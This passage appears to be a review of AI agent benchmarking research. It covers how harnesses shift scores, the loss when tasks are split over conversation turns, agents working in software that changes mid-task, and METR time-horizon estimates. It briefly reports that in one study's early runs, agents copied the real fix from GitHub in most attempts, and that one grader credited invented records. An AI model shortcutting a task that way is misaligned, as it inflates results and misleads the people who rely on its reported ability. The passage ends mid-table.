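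GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both did better with plain pixels than with numbered marks. More training on raw screenshots might explain this, but the experiment cannot show what the models trained on. Scores were 79–95% in a fourth version of the test, which used a separate harness called Browser-Use. This harness gives the model more information about the page and allows up to four actions per step, so the higher scores can't be attributed to any one feature.

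GPT-5 mini's 83% is better evidence of whether it understands the instructions, and its 49% of whether it can operate software that doesn't describe its elements.

### Task competence and interface competence

A coding agent may also score low in an unfamiliar harness because it finds the right fix but mishandles the command line. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes "task competence", the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a task, from "interface competence", the ability to carry out a solution through a particular harness. Its experiments train the two separately.

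The main student model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and learned mostly by imitating successful transcripts from the larger Qwen3-32B. One benchmark was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right functions during a conversation. The harnesses differed mainly in whether the model had to write its calls in its native tool-call format, in JSON or in Python.

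Training in one format could ruin performance in another. Before training, the student model solved 44.6% of the tasks in the native format and 33.5% in JSON. After it learned to imitate transcripts in the native format, it solved 53.8% in the native format and 0.1% in JSON.

Lee and colleagues devised harness rehearsal to teach a model to use an interface while teaching it as little as possible about the task. The prompt contains the solution, and the model only practises carrying it out. In one rehearsal, the model follows instructions to list the files in a folder, find the first name that doesn't begin with a dot, and create a new file with that name in its title. To do this, it has to write valid calls and read the results.

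To teach task competence, the researchers had the student imitate solutions to BFCL tasks in the other two formats. They then tested every combination in the native format.

| | No rehearsal | Rehearsal in the native format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No task training | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| Task training in other formats | 8.5% | 58.8% |

Each kind of training alone lowered the score, but the two together raised it by 14 points. If the separate effects had added up, the score would have fallen to zero. The interaction, which is the difference between the actual score and that expected score, is 62 points.

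The student that scored 8.5% in the native format had still learned the tasks, since it scored 47.4% in JSON and 52.5% in Python. It had lost the ability to work in the native format, and rehearsal restored it. With both kinds of training, it did about as well as a student that had practised the tasks in all three formats (59.0%). Rehearsal alone may have hurt because the student got used to prompts that spell out every step.

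The combination also worked best on two other benchmarks. On a set of medical record tasks, the student solved 3.7% without training, 2.0% after task training in other harnesses, 9.5% after rehearsal and 34.4% after both. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the scores in the same order were 18.0%, 19.8%, 20.0% and 37.0%. In the puzzle rehearsal, the student only copied out an answer from the prompt, so rehearsal is very unlikely to have taught it how to solve the puzzles.

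The collapse in JSON probably doesn't predict how models with broader training would perform. When the student trained in three harnesses at once, it mostly avoided such collapses, even in a fourth harness it had never used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, also did little harm to scores in other harnesses. Most of the experiments used the same 4B student, and Lee and colleagues repeated only some of them with another small model, Gemma-3-4B.

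### Dividing up the variation in scores

To see how much harnesses matter more generally, researchers can run several models in several harnesses and divide up the variation in the scores. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this in October 2026 with five open-weight models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running every combination three times. They write the score of model m in harness h on run r as

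y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α(m) is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ.
- β(h) is the same for the harness.
- γ(m, h) is the interaction: how much better or worse this pair does than the model and harness effects predict.
- ε(m, h, r) is how far a single run differs from the pair's average.

Because every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of these terms, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation:

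SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(repeated runs)

The ComponentBench scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 provide a small example, with two interfaces, structured text and pixels, in place of two harnesses. The average of the four scores is 74.3. GPT-5 mini's average is 8.3 points below that, and the average with structured text is 8.0 points above it. Adding these effects gives GPT-5 mini an expected score of 74.3 − 8.3 + 8.0 = 74.0 with structured text. It scored 83.1, so the interaction between model and interface is 9.1 points. Squaring the three effects gives their shares of the variation, which are 32% for the model, 29% for the interface and 39% for the interaction. Each combination was run only once, so variation between repeated runs can't be separated from these shares.

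In MedicalHarness, the model accounted for 58% of the variation on average, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The shares varied widely by type of task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. When they had to complete clinical data workflows, at which they rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model.

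Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues checked this on two kinds of task for each of the five models. In nine of the ten cases, the harnesses differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions that all of them answered. In the ZeroClaw harness, a Qwen model ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A hospital would rightly count these as failures, but they are weak evidence about how well the model understands medicine.

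### Large swings between harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models are closely matched. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the top six models in the standard harness.

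They also cite larger score differences from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one harness. On its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were almost 48 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues then ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They had chosen models with nearly equal coding scores and very different harnesses. The simplest harness could not retry after an error or shorten a long history, while the most elaborate could do both and also checked the model's work. The ratio therefore applies to this selection of models and harnesses, as they acknowledge.

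Some of the evidence from this experiment could also be due to chance. Two models switched rank in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points (65.1 and 25.9). Models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. Each combination was run only once, so the smaller gaps include an unknown amount of random variation between runs.

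### Comparing a harness change with a rerun

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much smaller harness effects in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. This comparison comes from the larger evaluation, not from Harbor-Index, the paper's selection of 82 hard tasks.

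The models in this evaluation ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap between them is no surprise. Each ran in only two harnesses, Terminus-2 and one from the model's own developer. The estimate also gives each harness a single average effect, so a harness that adds ten points for one model and takes away ten from another would appear to have no effect.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compare the effect of changing the harness with the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. They cite earlier work in which ten unchanged runs on SWE-bench Verified produced scores 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup. In their own study, they ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs. They then counted how many outcomes differed between two runs on the 45 hardest tasks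 in SWE-bench Verified.

| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching to a new harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the old one did. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total score, because some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail.

Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably did better on certain tasks. For two Qwen models, they looked at tasks where, in both the first and the second run, one of a pair of harnesses succeeded and the other failed. The same harness succeeded both times on five tasks, and the successful harness changed on seven. Chance may also explain part of a finding by Lee and colleagues, that the best harness missed 17% of the medical record tasks solved in any harness, because they counted single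 attempts.

On a larger set of about 445 tasks, with four models, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses. A single run can be misleading. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, its score in mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points below its score in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like a harness effect without the first run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

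There were two clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

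The experiment could easily have missed small harness effects. With 45 tasks, it would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. But the 34-point gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard amount to 17 of 50 tasks, far more than one would expect from the reruns in this study.

### Why the studies disagree

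Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compare. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are all mature products that let a capable model edit files and run tests. Swapping one for another is a smaller change than adding error recovery to a harness that has none, or moving a coding task from a coding harness to a general-purpose one.

Whether the harness or the model appears to affect scores more can depend on which models a study includes. Wang and colleagues compared the variance between harnesses with the variance between models on the patient-history tasks. The harness variance was 0.64 times the model variance with all five models, but 1.45 times with only the three models in their main table.

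Tasks and settings matter too. Qwen3.8-27B scored lowest in OpenCode in Liu and Han's tests of software repair, but on the workplace tasks in Harness-Bench it scored highest in OpenCode out of seven harnesses, 3.4 points above its score in Claude Code. A limit on reply length can lower scores by many points on tasks with long replies and have no effect on others.

The code that connects a harness to a benchmark, called an adapter, passes the task to the agent and returns its work to the grader. A poor adapter can also lower a score in a way that looks like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. The adapter made a difference of 54 points, which is larger than any of the harness effects above.

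Differences in network access can also outweigh the effect a comparison is meant to measure. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked access. If a study had given web access to only one of two harnesses, the difference in their scores would have reflected whether agents could copy the fix or had to write it themselves.

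### Ranking models and ranking packages

Leaderboards rank packages of a model and a harness, but readers often take them as rankings of models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rank packages and models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with other tasks of the same kind and, for models, with other harnesses. The rankings scored 0.94 to 0.99 for packages and 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

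The formula for models shows why a longer test doesn't solve the problem:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, H is the corresponding variance for particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but leaves H/h unchanged. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses.

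A harness can do so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. Once the models had to handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves and the grader checked the records, scores ranged from 0.974 (out of 1) for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two small or older open models.

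### Hidden abilities and scores that don't transfer

A low score in a new harness may hide an ability the model already has. An evaluator who had tested Lee and colleagues' student only in the native format would have seen 8.5% and concluded that task training had failed. Testing the same tasks in a second harness would have revealed the mistake, and so would rehearsal. If the score stays low in every harness, even after rehearsal, the better explanation is that the model can't do the tasks.

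A high score in a familiar harness may not carry over to others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. This doesn't matter to a company that will only use the model in the original harness. Anyone else needs a test in a harness the model wasn't trained on, but developers rarely disclose which harnesses they used in training.

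## Tests that give all the information at the start

A model given a static input, such as a GSM8K problem, doesn't have to find out what information is missing, as a travel agent must when a customer asks for a flight to Rome without giving a date. It also doesn't have to revise its answer when a new fact arrives, or deal with changes during the task, such as a seat that sells out between the search and the booking.

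A model could be good at one of these abilities and bad at another, so it matters which ones a test requires. A simulated user who volunteers every detail tests revision but gives the model little reason to ask questions. Games with unstated rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, require several of these abilities at once.

### A math problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues illustrate their method in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) with a GSM8K problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours.

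A user can split the same problem across five messages. The user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message: the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that waits for the fifth message before answering is solving the original problem. If it answers after the fourth, it will say three hours, which is correct given the first four messages. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, so the model has to start again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace them, and reply 4.2 hours, which ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time. A model that answers before the fourth message has to make up a number, and may later treat that number as something the user said.

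### The joined-message control

Splitting a problem may leave out a fact or make the wording harder to follow, so Laban and colleagues gave models three versions of each task.

- Whole: the original task in one message.
- Joined: all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, with an instruction to take every point into account.
- By turn: no more than one piece per message, with a reply from the model each time.

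The joined version is the key control because it uses the wording of the pieces but gives them all at the start, as the original does. A drop in performance from the whole version to the joined version measures the effect of splitting and rewording the task. A further drop from the joined version to the by-turn version measures the effect of spreading the task over a conversation. The wording of the joined and by-turn versions does not match perfectly, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and rephrased each piece to fit the conversation. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that simulation mistakes had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

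The experiment covered 600 tasks of six kinds and 15 models, with ten runs of each version. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score on the joined version but lost 39% of it by turn. These are GPT-4.1's scores:

| Task | Whole | Joined | By turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
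| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On Python functions, GPT-4.1 scored 24 points lower on the by-turn version than on the whole version, but it also scored 8 points lower on the joined version. Without the joined version as a control, the full 24-point drop would have been attributed to the conversation. On function calls, scores were higher on the joined version than on the whole version, so rewording explains none of the drop.

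The scoring in the by-turn version was generous, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as any of the model's answers was correct. The setup was also rather artificial, because few people reveal a request one fact at a time and the models had no warning that more facts were coming. But the size of the pieces doesn't seem to matter much. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages made the models much less reliable.

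Translation was an exception. The same two models received a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall. A new sentence rarely changes the correct translation of an earlier one, so the models had almost nothing to revise. This suggests that splitting a task across several messages does not by itself lower scores.

### Lower ability or lower reliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. For each task, they compared the scores from the ten runs:

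aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When the models received the information over several turns instead of all at once, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly lost reliability.

That conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six kinds of task are pass-or-fail, scored 0 or 100. A model that passes all ten runs of a task has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it passes only three of ten when the task is given turn by turn, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. Its average has dropped by 70 points, and the entire drop counts as lost reliability. The result shows that models could still solve most of the tasks in some conversations, but it is weaker evidence that their ability to handle conversations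 was nearly intact.

Making the models less random did not restore consistency when they received the task over several turns. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the whole task at once. When the task was spread over turns, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

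### Earlier replies and misread requests

On four of the task types, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% on the joined version and 59.1% when the facts were spread over several turns. In a further test, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every fact in one message, and the score rose to 76.6%. That message contained the same facts as the joined version, so most of the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the conversation before it.

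The conversation history includes the model's own replies, which may contain wrong answers and invented details. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of these replies using 2,973 finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again.

Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, compared with an average gap of about 19 points between the whole and by-turn versions. Scores on function calls rose by 22 points, while scores on code fell by 13, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower overall. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was almost the same when the researchers padded the replacements to the length of the original replies (6.8 points instead of 6.9), so the improvement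 did not come from shortening the history.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. The 64% figure probably overstates how much single replies matter, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and some bad conversations would have gone better on any rerun.

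Another explanation is that the model misunderstands what the user wants. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

On four of Laban and colleagues' task types, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% when it received the whole request at the start and 48.5% when the request was spread over several turns. (The paper reports 92.7% for the first figure, which does not match its four task scores.) If GPT-5.2 carries out the requests it understands with equal success in both versions, and never succeeds when it misunderstands, it understood the user in about 53% of the multi-turn conversations.

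Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting raised it to 73.9%.

They argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem by themselves, because users leave out information that the model needs. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which the user had supplied every fact by the last message. The rewriting model had only the same conversation and some general rules. One rule was to collect the user's facts and ignore the assistant's replies, which comes close to rebuilding the joined message.

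### Training a model to wait

Training narrows the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to hold back or ask for missing details until they had enough information. The researchers then trained each model to make the probabilities it gave to each token of an answer after the conversation more like its own probabilities after the joined message.

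They measured the share of the gap that training closed:

recovery = (by turn after training − by turn before) / (joined before − by turn before)

Training raised Phi-4's score on math problems given turn by turn from 61.2% to 82.4%. Before training, it scored 89.4% on the joined version, so training closed 75% of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B closed the whole gap, rising from 44.7% to 71.7%. The first stage of training, which taught it to wait, had raised its score only to 55.6%, so learning to wait was not enough. Telling models to wait, without training them, made little difference or lowered scores.

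Since no stronger model supplied the final answers, these models must already have been able to solve most of the problems they had been failing, so the low by-turn scores understated their ability. But in both the training conversations and the test, the user always supplies the missing facts in the end. The models may partly have learned how this simulated user behaves, which would be less useful with people who forget a detail or give up. In a preliminary test with one model, accuracy stayed similar when the user stated false values and later corrected them.

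### Newer models and changing requests

The gap is smaller in newer models but has not closed. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team ran a retest, the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues found a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest among their five models. They compared by-turn scores with scores on the whole version, so rewording could account for some of that gap.

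Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations backwards from existing benchmark tasks, so that the last request is always the original one and the original answer key still applies. On the way there, the user may reveal a detail, correct one (a restaurant in Brooklyn, not just anywhere in New York) or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Each kind of change happens twice. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

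| | GSM8K | Database queries | Web-style search | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete request | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

On math, GPT 5.5 handled new and corrected details almost perfectly, and switching tasks caused most of its errors. On search, gradual disclosure alone lowered scores the most. The samples are small: 200 math problems, 100 tasks each for databases and search, and 50 for SWE-bench Verified. The drop from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three tasks. The study also didn't include a version with the messages joined into a single prompt, so its results don't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the wording.

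Some of the lowest scores have little to do with how well the model understands the user. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on SWE-bench Verified after task switches, but Tack and colleagues report that it easily used up the harness's limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files.

Two checks suggest that much of the remaining loss occurs because models lose track of the request. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two new details but only 82% after two task switches. On database queries, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score after task switches from 65% to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the drop from 80%. GPT 5.5 apparently lost the other five points despite having the correct request.

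Neither study of changing details provides much evidence about whether models can find out what is missing, because the simulated user supplies it anyway. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses the by-turn design for questions that require document searches, 40.7% of replies asked for clarification and 44.2% attempted an answer. But these counts don't measure whether the models asked the right questions.

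### Medical advice and real users

Asking questions matters more in medical advice, because patients often don't know which symptoms are important. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average grade dropped from 75.2 for the first question in a thread to 59.0 for the next, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions may be harder. A version that gives models the same information all at once would show how much of the drop comes from the conversation.

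In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* that used people instead of the simulated user. The 1,298 participants in the UK read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and imagined facing them. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

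| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing an action. The models alone did better than these people, by a much larger margin for naming conditions (at least 60 points) than for choosing an action (at least 12). Even with the full description, the models chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases, so better conversations alone could not have fixed those errors.

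Users and models were both partly at fault. Some users left out important symptoms, and some left a relevant condition out of their answer even after the model had mentioned it. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Doctors also see patients who leave things out, and part of their skill is asking about the missing information.

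Communication therefore seems the best single description of the problem, as long as that includes the models' part in it. The 94.9% figure is more relevant to a claim about medical knowledge, but a claim that a chatbot helps the public recognize illness should rest on the comparison with the control group, which showed no benefit from using the models.

An equal-information test could show more precisely where the loss occurs. An evaluator would collect the symptoms each participant typed and give them to the model in one prompt. If the model still missed the condition, the participant had probably left out something essential. If it now found the condition, it had mishandled the original conversation. Comparing the model's advice with the participant's final answer would show how much was lost between the two.

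All three models date from 2024, so the trial's percentages may not apply to current systems. Newer models' progress with simulated users does not show whether real people would do better with them, because when Bean, Payne and colleagues had a language model play the patients, the results did not predict how real people would fare. A simulated patient tends to report symptoms clearly and follow advice. The same concern applies to the other studies of conversation in this section, which mostly used simulated users who always provided the missing facts.

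### Software that changes during the task

In all of these tests, the facts stay the same, even if the user reveals them late or asks for something else. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents in software whose records change while the agent works. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment. After the agent has seen a session's location, the software moves the session without announcing the change. The old page remains available and now shows the new location.

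Such a test can easily go wrong. For example, if the location changes before the agent opens the page, the agent never has outdated information. So the researchers ran scripts beforehand to check that each change happened at the right moment, that the task was still solvable and that the grader could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what the confirmation step displayed.

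| Information at the confirmation step | Successful bookings |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the session page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

Thirteen bookings succeeded when the agent was shown its current location but failed when it was given only the reminder. No bookings showed the opposite pattern, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5 followed the link in only one of its 16 attempts with the reminder. Displaying the location also saved the agent some of its 48 permitted actions, which may account for part of the benefit.

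In a second task, the agent approves insurance claims, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The correct amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims $900 with a deductible of $100, and the limit drops from $1,000 to $600. The agent should approve $600, but if it used the old limit, it would approve $800.

Opus 5 reopened the policy every time and approved all ten claims correctly without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. That improvement was significant in the planned test but not after the researchers corrected for the paper's 12 main tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from none to five of ten, which could be chance.

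Opus 5's opposite results on the two tasks may come from differences in the instructions. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change. The clinic instructions had no such hint, and a human assistant might not have checked the location again either. The harness could also matter, because it gave the agent only a short memo and its recent actions at each step.

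The records changed in all of these main comparisons, so the experiment measures how much showing the agent current information helps, not how much the changes hurt its performance. To measure the effect of the changes, an evaluator would run the same bookings with and without them and give the agent no extra information in either case.

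## Why success on short tasks may not extend to long ones

Each clinic booking in EnvOS allowed the agent up to 48 actions. Over that many, even a small chance of error at each action can ruin a large share of tasks. The simplest estimate assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that one error spoils the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

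p^n

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lifts success on 100-step tasks from 37% to about 90%. Solving for the length gives the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, it completes tasks of about 693 steps at the same rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it handle tasks about ten times as long.

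A short benchmark would barely show this improvement. On a test of 500 one-step questions, the first model would average five errors per run and the second would average 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task models can finish is still growing exponentially.

If errors accumulate at a steady rate, the short test measured the right skill too coarsely, but if the error rate rises as the task goes on, there is something the short test did not measure.

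### Repaired, spreading and clustered errors

Agents often notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the model completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% without repairs, if it has time to make them. A coding agent can correct many of its mistakes because failing tests point to them, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the message back.

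Errors can also cause more errors. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 5 may do the next 20 steps perfectly and still produce nothing useful. An agent may also produce a wrong figure, treat it as fact and base later steps on it.

Finally, errors may cluster in a few hard steps. If a model never fails on 95 steps of a 100-step task and succeeds on each of the other five 82% of the time, it completes 37% of such tasks, the same as with 99% accuracy on every step. With 100 more easy steps, it would still complete 37%, whereas a model with 99% accuracy on every step would complete 13%. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from a success rate measured at only one task length.

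### How METR estimates a time horizon

It is hard to count steps in real software work, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures length in human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and the researchers record how long they take.
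2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. For each AI model, the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A time horizon of four hours means that the model can replace four hours of human labor half the time, as Kwa explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). It does not mean that the model works for four hours, because models are usually much faster than people when they succeed.

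The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

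Horizon estimates for individual models have been imprecise, mainly because long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from the early data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The two-to-four-hour range had only six samples, mostly from hacking contests, and the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole curve.

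In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 still ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The statistical method also affects the estimates more when models solve most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. A gap of a few hours between two leading models therefore means little, though none of this casts doubt on a rise from one hour to more than a day.

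### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. On this account, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, like the radioactivity of a sample:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the p^n formula with human minutes in place of steps. Ord's rationale is similar, since a task may consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. Under this formula, the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours means that the chance of failure per human minute fell from about 1.2% to 0.04%, so success on one-minute tasks would have gone from 98.8% to 99.96%.

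The constant-rate account also predicts that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third (0.32) of its 50% horizon. This can be tested against METR's data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for one model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the 50% horizon and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon.

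| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
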